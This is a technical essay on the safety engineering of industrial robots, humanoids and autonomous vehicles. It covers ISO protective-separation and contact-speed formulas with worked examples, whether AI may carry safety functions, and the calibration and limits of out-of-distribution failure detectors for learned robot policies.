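The protective field has to be large enough for the robot to stop before a person reaches the robot. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for collaborative robots, gives a formula for the required distance. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, has since incorporated it. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the formula is now in a normative annex, which a manufacturer must follow to claim conformity. Part 1 of the new edition covers only industrial environments and excludes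 robots in places open to the public (ISO, 2025).

*Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives the formula as

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

where S_p is the protective separation distance. The other terms are:

- S_h, the distance the person covers before the robot has stopped. This is v_h × (T_r + T_s), where v_h is the person's speed towards the robot, T_r the system's reaction time and T_s the time the robot takes to brake to a standstill.
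- S_r, the distance the robot covers before it begins to brake, which is v_r × T_r, where v_r is the robot's speed towards the person.
- S_s, the robot's braking distance.
- C, the intrusion distance, which is how far a hand or arm can get past the edge of the monitored area before the sensor detects it.
- Z_d, the uncertainty in the person's measured position.
- Z_r, the uncertainty in the robot's position.

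In this example, a person walks at 1.6 metres per second and a robot moves at 1.0 metre per second. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the robot then needs 0.4 seconds and 0.2 metres to stop. The last three terms add up to 0.3 metres. The right-hand column shows the same robot with perception that takes 0.4 seconds longer.

| Part of the distance | 0.1 s reaction | 0.5 s reaction |
|---|---|---|
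| Person's movement | 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.80 m | 1.6 × 0.9 = 1.44 m |
| Robot's movement before braking | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m | 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.50 m |
| Braking | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Allowances | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| Total | **1.40 m** | **2.44 m** |

If a person and a robot approach each other at 2.6 metres per second, each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 26 centimetres to the distance they must keep apart. As the reaction time increases, the circle people have to stay out of grows from about 6 to about 19 square metres.

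A designer can also solve the formula for the robot's speed, which gives the fastest it may move at any given distance. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) uses this approach to plan robot paths. If the robot brakes at a steady rate a, S is the current distance and A is the sum of the allowances, then

v_r = √(v_h² + (aT_r)² + 2a(S − A)) − aT_r − v_h

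The robot in the example brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared and never goes faster than 1.0 metre per second.

| Distance to the person | Permitted speed, 0.1 s reaction | Permitted speed, 0.5 s reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 2.44 m | 1.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 1.80 m | 1.0 m/s | 0.56 m/s |
| 1.40 m | 1.0 m/s | 0.25 m/s |
| 1.00 m | 0.62 m/s | 0 |
| 0.70 m | 0.30 m/s | 0 |
| 0.46 m | 0 | 0 |

One of Negri's constraints requires the warehouse vehicle to stay farther from any person than its braking distance. If that means only the distance covered while braking, the required separation is much too short. For the robot above, it would be 0.2 metres, a seventh of what the formula requires.

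The formula can give too short a distance if its inputs are not cautious enough. The walking speed of 1.6 metres per second comes from ISO 13855, which uses 2.0 for a reaching hand. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes 0.8 because the working space is small. With the paper's other values and steady braking, the distance is about 35 centimetres, but it would be 63 at the speed of a reaching hand. Someone running at 3 metres per second towards the robot in the example would need 2.1 metres instead of 1.4.

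The allowances can also hide errors and assumptions. A robot arm's position error is typically 0.1 millimetres, which *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* treats as negligible, but the error in locating the person is larger because the scanner's resolution is low. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) builds the separation limit into the robot's own controller and predicts how close the robot and the person will get during a stop. It assumes that the person accelerates steadily and relies on C to cover any jerkier movement. That assumption is reasonable over a fraction of a second, but someone then has to show that C is large enough to cover both this movement and the reach of the person's arm.

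Learned perception usually hurts reaction time the most. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* notes that this time must include the software's worst-case delay and the effects of hardware faults, so an average is not enough. The framework leaves out braking distance because it is designed to slow the robot early enough to avoid a stop. That may suit planning software, but a safety layer must include braking distance in case the robot does have to stop.

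Keeping this distance slows production. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), the stop zone is a set of spheres around the robot's links that grow with the robot's speed. The software recalculates them ten times a second. Production took 11 percent longer than with no safety interventions, but a conventional scheme that slowed the robot according to distance took longer still.

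### How fast contact may be

The arm that holds a gearbox housing while a worker drives in the screws cannot stay 1.4 metres away. For such work the standards allow contact but limit its force. The designer treats the body part as a spring. In a collision, the energy of the movement, ½μv², goes into compressing the spring, which stores F²/2k. Setting the two equal gives the highest speed at which the force stays within the limit:

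v = F / √(μk)

Here F is the maximum permitted force, k is the stiffness of the body part, and μ is the reduced mass of the two bodies, m_r × m_h / (m_r + m_h). The mass m_r is the robot's effective mass at the point of contact, including its load, and m_h is that of the body part.

The 2016 edition of ISO/TS 15066 gives a hand an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms and a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre, or 75,000 newtons per metre. The force limit is 140 newtons for a trapped hand and twice that for a brief knock to a hand that can move away. A designer should check these inputs against the current edition before using them. For a robot with an effective mass of 10 kilograms, the reduced mass is 10 × 0.6 / 10.6, or 0.566 kilograms, and the limit is

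280 / √(0.566 × 75,000) ≈ 1.36 metres per second

A trapped hand can't recoil, so nearly all of the robot's mass contributes to the force on it, and the safe speed is much lower. Using 10 kilograms in place of the reduced mass, and the lower force limit, gives 140 / √(10 × 75,000), or about 0.16 metres per second. This figure is rough and optimistic because it ignores the motor, which may keep pushing. It is already below the 0.25 metres per second at which the simulation search by Huck and colleagues counted a robot as harmless.

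A speed that is safe for a hand may not be safe for a face, so the designer has to consider every body part that could be in the way. The formula also doesn't cover sharp edges. The standard has a separate procedure for these, which measures force and pressure on a test device. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* notes that biomechanical studies have analysed this procedure critically. The 2025 edition of the standard includes it only as guidance.

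### When the robot picks its own tool, load or route

Both calculations are for a particular machine with a known tool, load and location. A learned component that chooses the tool, load or location can make the calculations wrong without breaking any rule in the safety layer.

*Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* explains that the space a robot needs for stopping includes its tool and any attached part. An arm that picks up a tool 30 centimetres longer needs up to 30 centimetres more distance. The tool's shape can matter more than its length. A force of 140 newtons spread over a square centimetre may only bruise, but the same force on a screwdriver tip two millimetres square produces 25 times the pressure.

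How much a heavier load lowers the speed limit depends on which part of the body the robot hits and whether that part is trapped. If the robot's effective mass doubles from 10 to 20 kilograms, the limit for a free hand hardly changes, from 1.36 to 1.34 metres per second, because the hand is light and moves away. The limit falls by 23 percent for a torso with an effective mass of 40 kilograms, and by 29 percent for the trapped hand. A heavier load also takes longer to stop. If it doubles the total moving mass and the brakes are no stronger, the separation distance in the earlier example rises from 1.40 to 2.24 metres.

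The choice of route is a particular problem for the factory vehicle. On a ramp that descends one metre in ten, the same brakes need 1.94 metres to stop it. If the planner finds a shortcut between two racks, the assessor's assumption that people have room to move away no longer holds. Contact that would have pushed a worker aside may now crush the worker against a shelf, even though the vehicle is moving no faster.

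The usual approach is to calculate risk for the worst tool, load and route the machine can choose, then prevent it from choosing anything worse. A tool changer can accept only approved tools, a load sensor separate from the AI can block a heavy lift, and the safety layer can enforce map boundaries. The robot can then adapt freely within those limits. The loss of flexibility is a serious drawback for a humanoid sold mainly on its ability to use whatever tool is nearby.

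### When stopping is dangerous

A layer that can only stop the machine prevents harm only if the stopped machine is safe. If the arm's gripper opens when the power fails, the gearbox housing may land on the worker's feet. A gripper that closes by spring force avoids this, but it also keeps hold of a trapped finger. Similarly, if the harvester stops on a slope with its crane stretched out downhill and holding a log, it may be closer to tipping over than it was while moving.

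Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, recommends defining in advance an approved way to break off every action. Engineers then test the machine by withdrawing its permission to continue at random moments and checking whether it follows the plan. Random timing suits a learned component because nobody can list every position it might be in. However, by the rule of three, 300 interruptions without a bad outcome show only that fewer than about 1 percent would go badly.

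Cutting the power is usually the worst option for a two-legged robot, because the robot falls over. If it weighs 150 pounds (68 kilograms) and its centre of mass is 90 centimetres above the floor, the fall releases about 600 joules. In the contact calculation, the largest permitted impact to a hand involves about half a joule. Only part of the 600 joules would reach a bystander, but the gap is so large that limiting the robot's walking speed does little to reduce the danger of a fall.

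A safeguard can create a new hazard, as the American company Agility Robotics found with its humanoid robot, Digit. According to the company's *Built for the Real World*, Digit at first had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but when the controller lost contact with Digit, the robot fell. The company next put a safety computer inside the robot and gave it a *category 1 stop*, in which the machine comes to a controlled halt before the power goes off. Digit's motors keep their power until it can stop without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*.

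This solution weakens the separation between the safety layer and the rest of the robot. Digit can stop gently only if its balance control works during the stop, so the balance control is part of the safety function. If a developer trained that control instead of programming it, the safety layer depends on a learned component.

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) encounters this problem with a humanoid behind a light curtain, a row of beams that stops the robot when someone breaks them. Established methods can evaluate the sensors and safety controller, but the robot's own reaction does not yet have a validated failure rate. The robot's stopping time depends on its balance software and on where it is in its stride. The study therefore has to rely on the longest stopping time the researchers measured.

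The distance from the curtain to the robot follows the formula S = K × T + C, where K is the approach speed, T is the total stopping time, and C in millimetres is 8 × (d − 14), with d the width of the smallest object that the curtain can detect. For example, if T is one second and d is 30 millimetres, the distance for a walking person is 1.73 metres. But the humanoid may also be walking towards the curtain, which at half a metre per second adds another half metre. The study limits this extra distance by restricting the robot's speed and the points that it may walk to, and presents the result as an upper bound, not a certified distance.

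### A standard for robots that balance

No existing ISO safety standard covers these machines properly. According to BSI, the British standards body, the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that have to balance, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482, for service robots, does not apply to industrial sites.

The planned replacement is ISO 25785-1, which covers legged or wheeled industrial robots that could become unstable without power. ISO lists it as a committee draft under consultation, an early stage before wider voting. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), by Novanta, a company in the working group, dates the start of work to July 2025 and gives a three-year timeline, which suggests publication around mid-2028. Germany's standards body, DIN, plans to adopt ISO 25785-1 as a European standard.

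Even then, the standard will leave much unaddressed. It applies only where the public is kept out or has restricted access, and it excludes freezers and inherently dangerous loads, such as molten metal. A second part will cover installing the robots at a particular site. The standard also covers only misuse that the manufacturer can reasonably foresee, so it keeps the main assumption of conventional risk assessment.

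Manufacturers are not waiting for the standard. Agility unveiled the Digit 5 in September 2026 and designed it to work near people without barriers, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). It should ship in 2027, probably before the standard is published. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects several companies to take humanoids out of their safety cages within 18 months and thinks the rules are nowhere near ready. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with standards.

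### May AI carry a safety function?

The Digit 5 uses AI to detect people nearby, and then stops or sits down. Michael Bearman, whom MarketScale identifies as the safety officer of the warehouse-robot company Vecna Robotics, says in EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* that no robot should work this way. Bearman would let AI choose routes and learn from repeated trips, but not decide whether a vehicle stops before it reaches a worker. Bearman argues that nobody fully understands how an AI safety system will behave in every situation, so it has no true fail-safe. The kind of error that is an inconvenience when a chatbot makes up an answer can injure someone when a 3,000-pound vehicle makes it.

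A kitchen-appliance factory in Turkey shows that keeping safety functions strictly separate from the AI can work. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (Ünal, Okasha and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that moves a camera over cooker hoods to look for defects, with a worker close by. One learned component tracks the hoods and starts the inspection when a hood has stood still for more than three seconds. Another flags possible defects for the worker to check. The emergency stop and speed monitoring run on a separate industrial controller. If the tracker starts the arm at the wrong moment, the arm still moves at a restricted speed, and the worker can stop it without the AI.

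The time to check each hood fell from 82 to 61 seconds, so the separation still allowed a large gain in output. The defect detector was right only about 85 percent of the time, which was acceptable because a worker checked everything it flagged. That accuracy would be far too low for detecting people. The system also took about half a second from camera image to display. If the engineers had used it to trigger the protective stop, they would have had to keep the worker roughly 2.44 metres from the arm, as with the slower robot above, but the worker in this cell stands right beside it.

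The cell is weaker evidence about injuries, because its four performance indicators measure mental workload, job satisfaction, staffing and speed, not safety. The station also went from three workers to one, so there are fewer people for the arm to hit, regardless of how good the safety layer is.

Supporters of AI in safety functions reply that a simple scanner can detect an object but can't identify it. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* points out that driverless vehicles and other robots also enter an arm's workspace. If the arm slows for every vehicle delivering parts, the factory loses output without protecting anyone. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, a maker of humanoid robots argues that a robot coming down an aisle has to recognise a person as a person and "not a stone pillar" before it can respond properly.

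Fixed sensors also miss some hazards. A horizontal scanner detects only what crosses its beam, so it may miss someone leaning in above it. Bearman gives the example of a warehouse robot in New Jersey that punctured a can of bear repellent in 2018. More than 50 workers needed treatment on site, and 24 went to hospital. Bearman uses the accident to argue for risk assessments at each site. It is also a reason not to rely on a proximity scanner, which would not have prevented the puncture, though software that recognised the can might have helped.

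Both sides have something to sell, and both are partly right, because they tend to mean different uses of AI. A learned component can trigger stops that the fixed layer would not, for example when it recognises a person leaning over the beam. If it misses the person, the machine is no less safe than it was without the AI, provided nobody has relaxed the fixed limits. The extra stops may slow the work, and they have to be safe themselves, but Bearman's objection is weak against this use of AI.

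Letting the AI cancel a stop is much riskier. Suppose the factory vehicle may keep its speed whenever the software identifies an object as a pallet, and ten people an hour enter its protective field. If the software mistakes one person in 1,000 for a pallet, the vehicle fails to stop for a person about once every 100 hours. To meet the limit of one dangerous failure in a million hours, the software could make this mistake only once in 10 million encounters. Testing on that scale is rarely practical, particularly if the developer retrains the software every few months.

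One compromise lets the AI choose between full speed and a low speed, while the fixed layer enforces the low speed whenever anything is close. The vehicle no longer has to stop for every pallet, and a person it fails to recognise is bumped rather than crushed. This would suit light arms and slow vehicles with no pinch points. AI can also help outside the safety function. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, a camera system tracks where people walk and proposes better protective fields, but the laser scanner still stops the robot. An engineer has time to check the proposed fields before anyone relies on them.

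The compromise doesn't work for the humanoid, which can injure people by falling even at low speed. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) describes other safeguards that Agility is adding through a partnership with FORT Robotics. A manager gets a handheld stop control, and the robot gets information from beyond its own sensors. These should help, although somebody has to notice the danger before pressing the control. Agility also wants developers to measure the AI's performance, detect its failures and keep monitoring it after delivery.

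Those requirements are sensible, but there is no evidence yet that Digit 5 meets them. Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours at customers' sites. Even if they had no dangerous failures in that time, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 46 times the limit for level d. The robots were also earlier Digits working behind barriers, so their record provides almost no evidence of how well the new robot detects a person standing next to it.

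## Detecting that a situation is unfamiliar

Speed caps and protective fields don't cover some dangers, such as a bent trunk that springs sideways when a harvester's saw cuts through it. Developers therefore also add an *unfamiliarity detector*, which researchers call an out-of-distribution detector. This software flags inputs unlike those in a learned component's training data.

A machine that can detect unfamiliar situations doesn't need someone to list the dangers beforehand. For example, if a forestry harvester's software was trained on standing trees, a storm-damaged stand should look unlike anything in its training data. The harvester could then stop the saw and call the forester, even if no analyst had thought of bent trunks.

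### What a detector measures

A neural network turns each camera image into a long list of numbers, called *features*, before it produces its output. Engineers record the features of the training images, and some detectors calculate how far the features of a new image are from them.

Other methods measure disagreement among several networks trained on the same data, because such networks tend to agree about familiar images but not about strange ones. Running them all takes time, and Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2026) warn in *RAPT* that this approach can miss a change in the surroundings when the robot's control software is confidently wrong.

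Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, use two small networks to detect unfamiliar scenes. One has fixed random settings. The other learns to reproduce the first one's output using only data from successful runs, so their outputs nearly match on a familiar scene and differ more on a new one. The researchers also draw many plans from the robot's *policy*, the learned component that turns sensor readings into movements, and measure their entropy, which is low when the plans fall into a few tight groups and high when they are widely scattered. Simple spread can mislead because a robot that can grasp a cup from the side or from above produces two groups of very different plans, both of which work.

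The third kind of signal is a mismatch between prediction and observation. Munn and colleagues predict a walking humanoid's next joint and balance readings from the previous ones and the command just sent. If someone has hung a weight on the robot, the readings differ from the prediction. The detector checks each reading separately as well as the average, because averaging over the whole body can easily mask one failing motor.

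### From camera image to alarm

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) combines two signals in a simple detector that monitors a vision-language-action model. This model is a policy that receives camera images, the robot arm's position and an instruction in words. It plans a short stretch of movement, carries out the first part and then plans again.

Before the robot starts work, the engineers pass the training data through the policy once and record the average features, μ, and how the features vary together, Σ. This takes about an hour. During work, the detector takes the new features, f, and calculates

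d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

This is the squared *Mahalanobis distance*, which accounts for unusual combinations of values as well as unusual individual values. Suppose two features normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. If both are 1.5 standard deviations above average, d² is about 2.4. If one is 1.5 above and the other 1.5 below, d² is 45, even though neither value is unusual by itself. The detector calculates d² for every step of the planned movement and keeps the largest.

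The other signal is whether the robot keeps changing its plan. Each new plan overlaps the unused part of the previous one, so the detector measures how far apart the two are and divides by how far the arm is about to move. A disagreement of two centimetres matters little in a 20-centimetre swing and a lot in a one-centimetre insertion. Because good runs also include some replanning, the detector smooths the result:

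score = 0.9 × previous score + 0.1 × new disagreement

It raises an alarm if either the distance or the smoothed score crosses its threshold. These checks add one to three milliseconds to a planning step that takes 77 to 136 milliseconds.

The smoothing adds a much longer delay. If the disagreement jumps from zero to twice the threshold and stays there, the score takes seven rounds of planning to reach the threshold. If the robot replans twice a second, that is about three seconds, in which a person can walk almost five metres. The distance signal has no smoothing and can trigger an alarm at once, which is a good reason to have both signals.

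### Setting the threshold

Most of these detectors get their thresholds from *conformal calibration*. Engineers collect n runs that went well and note the highest score in each. They choose the share of good runs, α, in which they will accept a false alarm. Then they sort the n scores from lowest to highest and set the threshold at the score with rank

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 99 runs and α at 5 percent, the threshold is the 95th lowest score. If the next good run is of the same kind as the 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. Only five of those places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 5 percent.

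The guarantee is therefore that a new run that goes well, under the same conditions as the calibration runs, has at most a 5 percent chance of triggering an alarm at any point. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) states this condition more strictly, requiring the calibration runs and the new run to be independent draws from the same source. The 5 percent is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. With 20 runs, the formula sets the threshold at the highest of the 20 scores, and about one such set in twenty will produce false alarms in at least 14 percent of good runs.

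Calibration uses no examples of dangerous situations, so it cannot guarantee how many of them the detector will catch. A detector that produced random numbers would pass calibration with the same guarantee and would catch 5 percent of failures. Römer and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee about failures would require examples of them, which are dangerous to collect and too varied to collect completely.

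Even the limit on false alarms no longer holds once conditions change. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, calibrated detectors on a two-armed robot that folds a towel and wipes up spills. They then crumpled the towel and put a blue spatula beside it, or gave the robot a green towel when it had trained with white and grey ones. Most detectors flagged far more of the successful runs, in some cases nearly all. Xu and colleagues suggest that some of these alarms were justified, since the robot was slow and jerky even when it finished the job. Recalibrating with successful runs from the new setting helped, but someone has to know the setting has changed and collect those runs. Gradual changes over months cause the same problem with less warning.

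A partial remedy is to include varied conditions in both training and calibration. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) added runs with clutter, distracting objects and reworded instructions to both. Detection improved for all four policies tested, two in simulation and two on a real arm. For one of the real-arm policies, the score that balances missed failures against false alarms rose from 0.41 to 0.54. However, most of the test runs failed, so a detector that flagged every run would have scored 0.73.

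### A hundred false alarms for each real one

Suppose that 1 decision in 10,000 is truly unfamiliar. A detector catches 95 percent of these and falsely flags 1 percent of the rest, which sounds excellent. In a million decisions, it catches 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 familiar ones. The share of alarms that are real is

95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.009

or slightly less than 1 in 100.

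If the factory vehicle makes one decision a second, it has 36 false alarms per hour of driving and a real one about every three hours. If it stops for 30 seconds each time, it loses 18 minutes per hour of driving. No factory would accept that for long, so somebody would raise the alarm threshold or switch the detector off.

The effect on people may be worse. In 40 hours of driving, the vehicle produces about 1,440 false alarms and 14 real ones. A worker who learns to ignore the alarm will be right about 99 times in 100, so more training is unlikely to change the habit. Only a much lower false-alarm rate will solve the problem. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector can falsely flag only about 1 in 10,500 familiar decisions.

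Calibrating the alarm threshold on whole runs instead of single decisions can keep false alarms rare. If a vehicle's deliveries take ten minutes and the engineers accept a false alarm in 5 percent of them, there will be about one false alarm every three hours of driving. This calibration raises the threshold, so the detector also catches fewer real problems. When Munn and colleagues allowed false alarms in only 0.5 percent of normal simulated runs, their detector caught between 67 and 75 percent of the anomalies, depending on the task. The best of the older methods caught between 30 and 44 percent.

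This problem tends not to show up in published experiments because their robots fail so often. *SAFE* (2025) tested a detector on a real robot arm with 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each task. With equal numbers of successes and failures, 99 percent of the alarms from the detector in the example above would be correct.

### What the robot experiments found

Seligmann and colleagues tested their detector on six real tasks with two policies, X-VLA and π0.5, using about 80 runs for each policy. They calibrated it on 20 successful runs at the 5 percent level. The table omits one task, stacking cups, because the published figures for the two policies are identical, which looks like a copying error.

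| Task | X-VLA: failures caught | X-VLA: good runs flagged | π0.5: failures caught | π0.5: good runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 52% | 0% | 82% | 14% |
| Drawer | 96% | 7% | 69% | 33% |
| Kitchen | 100% | 14% | 89% | 12% |
| Stack T | 89% | 0% | 66% | 0% |
| Mixer | 92% | 17% | 33% | 0% |

The same method caught every failure in one case and a third of them in another, partly because the calibration set is small. The threshold is the highest of 20 scores, so one odd but successful run can raise it enough to hide many failures. The false alarm rate also varied widely. Each of the two signals is allowed to flag 5 percent of good runs, so together they should flag at most about 10 percent, but they flagged more in half of the cases. Some of the good figures are weak evidence. X-VLA's false alarm rate of 0 percent on Stack T apparently rests on one or two good runs, because it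 almost never succeeded at that task.

Earlier results were similar. Xu and colleagues tested their detectors on 50 runs with the towel robot. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs that raised no alarm. Guessing would score 50 percent. Choosing the best detector for each situation after the runs gave an average of about 74 percent, but a factory can't choose that way. Römer and colleagues reached 85 percent on folding a rope into a pretzel and 96 percent on pushing a chair. The alarm came about a third of the way through the time allowed for the pretzel and slightly earlier for the chair. They had only ten successful runs for calibration on each task, too few to support a false-alarm limit below 1 in 11.

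*SAFE* trains a detector on both failed and successful runs, then uses it to detect failures in tasks it has never seen. In simulation, given a random failed run and a random successful run of an unseen task, the better version of the detector gives the failed one the higher score about 78 percent of the time. A simple distance measure that uses the same failures does so about 74 percent of the time. So examples of failure help with new tasks, but training a network on them works only slightly better than measuring distances.

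The humanoid trials are the most relevant to balance and falling. Munn and colleagues ran a Unitree G1 through 15 normal runs and 63 with something wrong, such as a push, a collision, an extra load, a failed motor or noisy sensors. The detector caught 89 percent of the abnormal runs. It checks the robot 50 times a second, and each check takes less than two milliseconds. Fifteen normal runs are far too few to confirm a false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent, because even no false alarms in 15 runs would be compatible with a rate of 18 percent.

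The newest detector also tries to explain its alarms. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) break the policy's internal activity into named features, such as "gripper near the bowl" and "gripper closing next". If the second is active while the first is not, the robot is probably about to close its gripper too early. On a real arm that puts a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, the best version caught 8 of 11 failures with one false alarm. Half of these alarms came at least two seconds before the operator stopped the arm. The operator usually took about two seconds to react, so a typical alarm came at roughly the moment things went wrong. When the task was stacking two cups inside a third, the detector caught every failure on the second cup but none on the first, because runs that failed on the first cup ended before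 any stage at which the detector had learned to recognise failure.

A detector should at least outperform a simple timer, since failed runs usually last longer than successful ones. Römer and colleagues found that methods which add up scores over a whole run catch failures mostly because of this extra length. In simulation, Ahmed and colleagues found that a timer went off 49 to 158 steps after the failure began, compared with 10 to 28 for their detector. The earlier warning helps, but a detector that reacts after the failure has begun still leaves the machine little time to protect anyone.

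### Unfamiliar is not the same as dangerous

Unfamiliar situations are not always more dangerous. Repainting a factory floor changes every image from the vehicle's camera without putting anyone in more danger. *SAFE* makes the same point about general-purpose robots, which meet new tasks all the time and can often do them. The policies it reviews succeed at 80 to 90 percent of familiar tasks and 30 to 60 percent of new ones, so treating everything new as a failure would stop robots during many tasks they could complete. The detector can also miss danger in a familiar place. The vehicle has passed the blind corner thousands of times, so the detector raises no alarm when the vehicle takes it too fast.

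Römer and colleagues try to separate the two by raising an alarm only when the scene looks new and the plans are scattered. Averaged over their five tasks, this caught 91 percent of failures but also flagged 35 percent of good runs. The conformal guarantee does not cover the kind of threshold used here. With a more cautious threshold and an alarm whenever either sign appeared, they caught 93 percent of failures and flagged 57 percent of good runs. They suggest this second version where a failure could injure people. That is the right priority, but a machine that raises an alarm in more than half of its good runs would be very hard to keep in use.

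A detector can also have the same blind spot as the policy. Chambers warned of this for anomaly detectors trained on the same data as the main AI. If the vehicle's network produces nearly the same features for a crouching worker as for a box, a detector that measures distance between features will classify the worker as familiar. Seligmann and colleagues found failures of this kind on their robot, in which the features and the plans both looked normal for too long. They say their detector cannot be the only protection around people.

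The type of sensor also limits what a detector can pick up. Munn and colleagues' detector uses only the humanoid's readings of its own body, so it can detect a collision but not a person who is about to be hit.

Except in the humanoid trials, "failure" in these experiments means a failed task, such as an unfolded towel or a lid in the wrong place. A run in which the robot folded the towel but hit someone with its elbow would count as a success. The detection rates are therefore poor estimates of how many injuries a detector would prevent. An alarm is at most one input to an estimate of the current risk, along with who is nearby and how fast the machine is moving, so the absence of an alarm should never be a reason to relax a speed limit or shrink a protective field.

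### What to do when the alarm goes off

Stopping is the obvious response and works well for the factory vehicle if alarms are rare. It can fail by coming too late, blocking an aisle that people need, or leaving the machine in a dangerous position. *Knowing Their Limits*, from Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, describes a stop for humanoids in which the robot first returns to a neutral stance with its arms at its sides. Even this can be unsafe if people are close by, the floor is slippery or the robot is holding something. The institute and Siemens used simulation to work out when such a stop is possible, and built a monitor, PRISM, that warns an operator when it may not be. Siemens demonstrated it on a robot slightly more than four feet tall. The warning is useful because an unfamiliarity alarm does little good if it arrives when the robot can no longer stop safely. One of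 the project's researchers expects that robots could later use the monitor themselves, to spend less time in positions where they may be unable to stop safely.

Slowing down loses less time than stopping, so it suits a detector with many false alarms. In the earlier example, if the vehicle halves its speed for ten seconds at each alarm, it loses three minutes for each hour of driving instead of 18. If the alarm persists, the vehicle can stop. But slowing down doesn't help when the danger has little to do with speed. A harvester that cuts slowly through a trunk under tension still releases the trunk, and a humanoid may be less stable if it slows down mid-step.

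The machine can also ask a person. Xu and colleagues summarise a 2023 study in which Ren and colleagues used conformal calibration to decide when a robot with a language-model planner should ask for help. The robot asked if more than one action remained plausible after calibration. This helps with ambiguous instructions, such as which of two bowls to pick up, but not when the planner assigns high confidence to a wrong action. Similarly, at the kitchen-appliance factory in Turkey, Ünal and colleagues flag low-confidence predictions before they become robot commands, although they don't report how often this prevented a mistake. Asking adds little work there because a worker already checks the suspected defects, including false ones on white cooker hoods, where the detector misclassifies the backlit buttons as damage.

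Asking a person for help fails if nobody answers in time, so the machine needs something safe to do while it waits. It also fails if the person doesn't understand the problem. The explanations that Ahmed and colleagues generate could help, but so far they are unreliable. They correctly identified three of the eight stove failures that the researchers could check.

Finally, the machine can hand control to a simpler program with fixed rules. The factory vehicle might follow a marked lane at walking pace until it reaches a parking bay. Engineers can verify such a program much more thoroughly than a learned planner, and the work doesn't have to stop completely. But the program has to take over from whatever position the learned planner left the vehicle in, perhaps halfway through a turn between two racks. It also needs its own way of sensing the surroundings, because if it relies on the camera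 software that triggered the alarm, the vehicle may still hit the crouching worker.

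## Recalculating risk while the machine works

*Runtime risk assessment* tries to measure how much danger people are in, which an unfamiliarity alarm does not show. While the machine works, software repeatedly estimates how likely the machine is to hurt somebody and how badly, and adjusts its behaviour accordingly. Wardziński proposed the idea in 2008 as "dynamic risk assessment". In *Safety of Autonomous Cognitive-oriented Robots* (2013), Ertle built it into a robot's planning software, which assessed the risks of possible upcoming situations before the robot acted.

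### The loop

Suppose the factory vehicle is approaching a workstation and someone is standing beside the aisle. The software goes through five steps:

1. It measures where the person is, how they are moving and how fast the vehicle is going.
2. It estimates what the person might do in the next second or two, with a probability for each possibility.
3. For each possibility, it works out whether the vehicle would hit the person and how bad the injury would be.
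4. It adds up the results and compares the total with a limit that the designer has set.
5. It keeps going, slows down, takes another path or stops.

Then it starts again with new measurements, often several times a second.

The machine's own condition matters too, because a person three metres away is in more danger from a vehicle with worn brakes. Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, give the example of a round baler that controls the speed and steering of the tractor pulling it. Different manufacturers make the two machines, so the baler's designers cannot know in advance how dependable the tractor's functions are. Each machine therefore carries a digital certificate that lists its guarantees and the conditions under which they hold. The baler's software checks these guarantees during work and can set a maximum speed to match.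 This part of the loop is much easier than predicting what people will do, because it needs only yes-or-no logic that engineers can develop by ordinary methods.

### A worker who is probably walking past

A robot arm moves parts across a bench at up to 1.0 metre per second, and a worker walks past 0.9 metres away. Subtracting 0.3 metres for measurement errors leaves 0.6 metres, which a hand reaching in at 2 metres per second would cover in 0.3 seconds. The arm takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared, so it can lose only 0.5 metres per second before contact. A fixed rule based on the worst case, in which the worker reaches in, therefore limits the arm to 0.5 metres per second whenever anyone is this close.

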